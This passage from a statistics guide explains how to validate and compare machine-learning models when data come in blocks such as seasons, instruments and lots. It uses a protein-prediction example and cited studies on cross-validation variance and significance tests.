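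A forward test trains only on earlier seasons. The company can predict 2023 from 2022, 2024 from the previous two seasons, and 2025 from the previous three. These tests match the planned use, but there are only three, and the earliest trains on just 300 scans. If mills keep a model for two harvests, the company also needs to test two seasons ahead, which it can do only for 2024 and 2025.

A reasonable compromise is to rank models by leave-one-season-out validation and then check the ranking with the forward tests. The forward tests are closer to the real task, but their smaller training sets may account for any disagreement between the two rankings.

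### How many blocks there really are

The company's 1,200 scans provide much less evidence about seasons than the number suggests. *Model validation in machine learning* gives a rough formula for the effective sample size, the number of independent records that would carry as much information:

$$N_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here $N$ is the number of records, $m$ is the number per block, and $\rho$ is the correlation between records in the same block. With 300 scans per season and a correlation of only 0.2, the 1,200 scans are equivalent to about 20 independent scans. As the correlation approaches 1, this number falls toward 4, the number of seasons. According to the same guide, ten thousand images from three hospitals still provide only three tests of how a model transfers to a new hospital.

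The company can therefore test models well on new lots, because it has 200 of them, but less well on new instruments or seasons, because it has only 6 instruments and 4 seasons. The 24 tests that combine a new instrument with a new season are not independent, because each season appears in six of them and each instrument in four.

### The same blocks for every model

Some blocks are much harder to predict than others, so models should be compared on the same blocks. In *Block cross-validation for species distribution modelling*, a tutorial for their software, Valavi, Elith and colleagues (2026) use the same five spatial folds to score three models that predict where a simulated species occurs in Australia. The table gives the AUC for a logistic regression, boosted trees, and MARS, which fits curves made of straight segments.

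| Held-out fold | Logistic regression | MARS | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.878 | 0.868 | 0.914 |
| 2 | 0.952 | 0.941 | 0.928 |
| 3 | 0.889 | 0.886 | 0.899 |
| 4 | 0.808 | 0.833 | 0.836 |
| 5 | 0.934 | 0.871 | 0.886 |
| Average | 0.892 | 0.880 | 0.893 |

Boosted trees led on three folds and logistic regression on two, and their averages were nearly equal. An analyst who tested logistic regression only on fold 4 and boosted trees only on fold 2 would see a gap of 0.12, almost entirely because the folds differ. On the training data, boosted trees had the highest AUC every time, at about 0.97.

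### The mix of known and new blocks

The company may also have to serve several kinds of customer with one model. Suppose it is choosing between the rigid and flexible models from the earlier block-offset example, with instruments as the blocks. The rigid model has an average squared error of 2.30 on every instrument. The flexible model's error is 1.19 on the six known instruments and 2.59 on new ones. If a share $p$ of samples comes from new instruments, the flexible model's overall error is

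$$1.19(1-p) + 2.59p = 1.19 + 1.40p$$

This equals 2.30 when $p = 1.11/1.40$, or about 79%.

| Share from new instruments | Rigid | Flexible | Flexible on known instruments, rigid on new ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.30 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| 60% | 2.30 | 2.03 | 1.86 |
| 79% | 2.30 | 2.30 | 2.07 |
| 100% | 2.30 | 2.59 | 2.30 |

If all instruments handle equally many samples, the flexible model is the better single choice until about 23 new instruments are in use alongside the original six. A random split would rank the flexible model first whatever share of samples came from new instruments, while leave-one-instrument-out would always rank the rigid model first.

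The strategy in the last column does better than either model alone whenever the customers are mixed. The company knows which instrument it is supplying, so it can install the flexible model on the six known instruments and the rigid one on the rest. A single compromise model is necessary only when nobody can tell in advance whether a block is new.

The 79% threshold is only as reliable as the errors used to calculate it. If the flexible model's error on new instruments were 2.45, the threshold would be 88%, and if it were 2.75, the threshold would be 71%. When the expected share is near the threshold, the two models will perform about equally well, and the company can choose between them on other grounds. If deployment cases differ in more than one way, the company can extend the calculation with the weighting methods described earlier.

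### How certain the order is

Suppose the company compares PLS with a neural network using leave-one-season-out validation. The error of PLS is lower by 0.06, 0.02, −0.01 and 0.05 percentage points of protein in the four seasons, or 0.03 on average. The standard deviation of the four differences is 0.032, so the standard error of the average is $0.032/\sqrt{4} = 0.016$. With four values, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 3.18, so the interval is 0.03 ± 0.05, or −0.02 to 0.08. It includes zero, so four seasons aren't enough to tell which model is better. If the average and standard deviation stayed the same, it would take seven seasons for the interval to exclude zero.

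Even that is too optimistic, because the calculation treats the four differences as independent. Any two training sets share two seasons, and each test season is in the training data for the other three tests. If training on an unusual 2023 harvest made the network less accurate, it would affect three of the four differences.

Let each of the $J$ differences have variance $\sigma^2$, and let $\rho$ now be the correlation between any two of them. The usual formula estimates the variance of their average as $\sigma^2(1-\rho)/J$, on average, but the true variance is

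$$\frac{\sigma^2}{J}\bigl(1+(J-1)\rho\bigr)$$

A positive correlation among the differences makes the estimated variance of their average too small, because it brings the differences closer together and makes their average vary more. With $J=4$ and $\rho=0.25$, the true variance is 2.3 times the estimate, so the interval should be ± 0.08 instead of ± 0.05.

O'Connell and Speiser (2026), in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, derive an exact formula for the variance of a cross-validation score from each record's two roles, as test case and as training data. They show that k-fold cross-validation avoids some of the noise of repeated random splits because it uses every record equally often in each role. Their theory assumes independent records, so it doesn't directly cover records grouped by season or instrument. By analogy, though, the company should hold out each of its blocks in turn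 rather than draw some at random.

#### How often researchers ignore the problem

*Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 210 studies from high-impact journals that compared models using results from cross-validation folds. Of these studies, 97% used a test that treats the folds as independent.

Zeng and colleagues made two copies of a dataset and independently scrambled the same share of labels in each. They trained the same algorithm on both copies, so neither model had a true advantage. A sound test at the 5% level should report a difference at most 5% of the time. Across 420 scenarios, the usual tests reported one about 19% of the time with one round of ten-fold cross-validation, and 77% of the time with 30 rounds. Repeating cross-validation adds more values to the test but no new data, so a small accidental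 difference eventually looks significant.

A single round of cross-validation can't reveal the correlation, because the average and spread of the differences are two numbers and there are three unknowns (the true average, the variance and the correlation). The corrected resampled t-test gets around this by assuming that the correlation equals the share of the data in each test set. In the standard error, it replaces $1/J$ with

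$$\frac{1}{J} + \frac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}$$

For the company, this is $1/4 + 1/3$, which gives the ± 0.08 interval above. The assumption does not always hold. In the main simulations, the corrected test's false-positive rate was significantly above 5% in 19% of scenarios with five folds and 44% with ten, although the test performed well in a second set of simulations.

Zeng and colleagues prefer their own test, SHARP. It repeatedly divides the data into two random halves and cross-validates the models separately within each. The two halves share no records, so their results are independent, which allows estimates of both the variance and the correlation. SHARP controlled false positives reliably, and one version detected real differences more often than any other valid test in the main simulations. However, each model trains on less than half the data, and the best model for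 a small dataset may not be the best for a large one.

SHARP could work for the company's comparison on new lots, with 100 lots in each half. It is impractical for seasons because each half would contain only two, so every model would train on just one, and four seasons can be divided into pairs in only three ways. The corrected interval is a better choice for seasons, but only as a rough guide, because the simulations used random folds of individual records rather than whole blocks.

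When researchers have two to five separate datasets, Zeng and colleagues recommend running a valid test on each and checking whether the results agree. For more than five, they recommend the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which takes one difference between the models per dataset and ranks these differences by size. With $n$ datasets, its smallest possible two-sided p-value is $2/2^n$, which is 0.063 for five and 0.031 for six. Five datasets are therefore too few to reach the 5% level, even if one model wins on all of them.

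#### Close competitors

When two models are very similar, more data does not always make the comparison between them reliable. Bayle, Janson and Mackey (2025), in *The Relative Instability of Model Comparison with Cross-validation*, compared two LASSO regressions with slightly different penalties. Standard intervals were accurate for the error of one model but far too narrow for the difference between the two. As the dataset grows, the two models' predictions converge, so the variation used to compute the interval shrinks. The effect of changing a single training record also shrinks, but not fast enough to make the interval valid. An interval method that works for each model separately may therefore fail when used to rank them.

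Intervals for a single model can also be unreliable. For 1,833 datasets, Roth built nominal 95% intervals from the spread between folds. These intervals contained the AUC measured on separate held-out data only about 55% of the time.

Tests can also miss a real difference between two models, so if a test finds no significant difference on four seasons, the company shouldn't conclude that the models are equally good. Sziklai, Baranyi and Héberger (2024), in *Does cross-validation work in telling rankings apart?*, compared several tests on pairs of rankings. The Wilcoxon test produced too many false positives, while two tests based on repeatedly halving the data often missed real differences.

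### With one or two blocks

If the company had only one instrument, no split of its data could show how a model performs on another, and a random split would measure performance only on the one it has. The company could hold out lots or weeks to see whether the models cope with smaller changes, or artificially shift the wavelengths of the test scans to see which model is more sensitive to the shift, but neither test would replace a second instrument. Scanning even a few dozen stored samples on a borrowed instrument would be more useful than thousands of extra scans on the first. Until then, the company should say that it hasn't tested the model on other instruments, and ask each buyer to check it against some local laboratory measurements.

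With two instruments, the company can train on each and test on the other, but two results are very weak evidence about a ranking. If two models were equally good and the tests were independent, one of them would win both tests half the time. The confidence interval is also extremely wide. For example, if the differences between the models are 0.06 and 0.02, the average is 0.04 with a 95% interval of ± 0.25. Each training set contains only one instrument, so the company can't use a blocked inner split and should fix the models' settings in advance. Unless one model is clearly better in both tests, it may be safer to choose the one with the smaller error in its worse test.

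A team can still test models on one kind of block when it has too few of another. For example, a company with data from six instruments but only one season can compare models on held-out instruments, as long as it doesn't present the result as a test of how they will perform next year.

### Checking that the split is realistic

The company can use adversarial validation to check how unfamiliar the deployment data are before it has any protein values for them. It trains a classifier to separate the training scans from the first scans made by new instruments in the new season. It has to keep each lot together in this test too, or the classifier may succeed by recognising lots.

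The result is most useful when compared with the same measurement for each candidate split. Suppose the classifier distinguishes deployment scans from training scans with an AUC of 0.93. Its AUC for distinguishing held-out scans from their training data is 0.52 when the company holds out lots, 0.71 for a season, and 0.91 for an instrument and a season together. By this measure, the last split comes closest to deployment.

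This check covers only the inputs, so it can miss a concept shift like the one in the wheat table. To detect such a shift, the company needs laboratory measurements for at least some of the new samples.

*Model validation in machine learning* suggests several other checks:

- **Test at a higher level.** If the error rises sharply when the company holds out seasons instead of lots, the models depend on knowing the season.
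- **Try to predict the block.** If a classifier can identify the instrument from a scan, the protein model could do so too, though it may not.
- **Shuffle the labels.** After the company shuffles the protein values and repeats the whole analysis, the models should do no better than predicting the average.

Shuffling the protein values scan by scan can reveal leakage from preprocessing, but it can't reveal a model that recognises lots, because the scans of a lot no longer share one value. The company should also shuffle the values lot by lot, so that all six scans of a lot still share one value. If a model then predicts well on a random split, it must be recognising the lots.

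### What to report

The company should publish the results for known and new blocks side by side:

| Test | Blocks | Training scans | Rigid error | Flexible error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New lots, known instruments and seasons | 200 lots | 960 | 2.30 | 1.19 |
| New instrument in a new season | 6 instruments, 4 seasons | 750 | 2.30 | 2.59 |

A reader can then see that the models' ranking changes and work out which model suits a particular mill. The training sets differ in size, so the company should also repeat the first test with 750 scans, as in the size-matched control for rice. *Model validation in machine learning* advises against averaging the two kinds of score because they measure different things. A plain average assumes that half of all cases come from new blocks. An average weighted by the expected share of cases from new blocks is useful if the company reports that share and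 both scores.

An evaluation should also report each block's result. When blocks differ in size, the average over all samples can differ from the average over blocks. Suppose one instrument supplied 900 scans with an average error of 1, and five others supplied 60 scans each with an average error of 3. The average error is 1.5 over all scans and 2.7 over instruments. The average over instruments is more relevant to someone buying a new instrument.

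Readers also need to know how the company compared the models. Zeng and colleagues found that 54% of the 1,875 studies that compared models did not clearly report a statistical test or confidence interval for the comparison. They ask researchers to state the number of folds and repetitions, the exact test, and how many values went into it. For a blocked split, the company should also report what defined a block, how many blocks it held out, how far apart in time the training and test data were, and which data it left unused.
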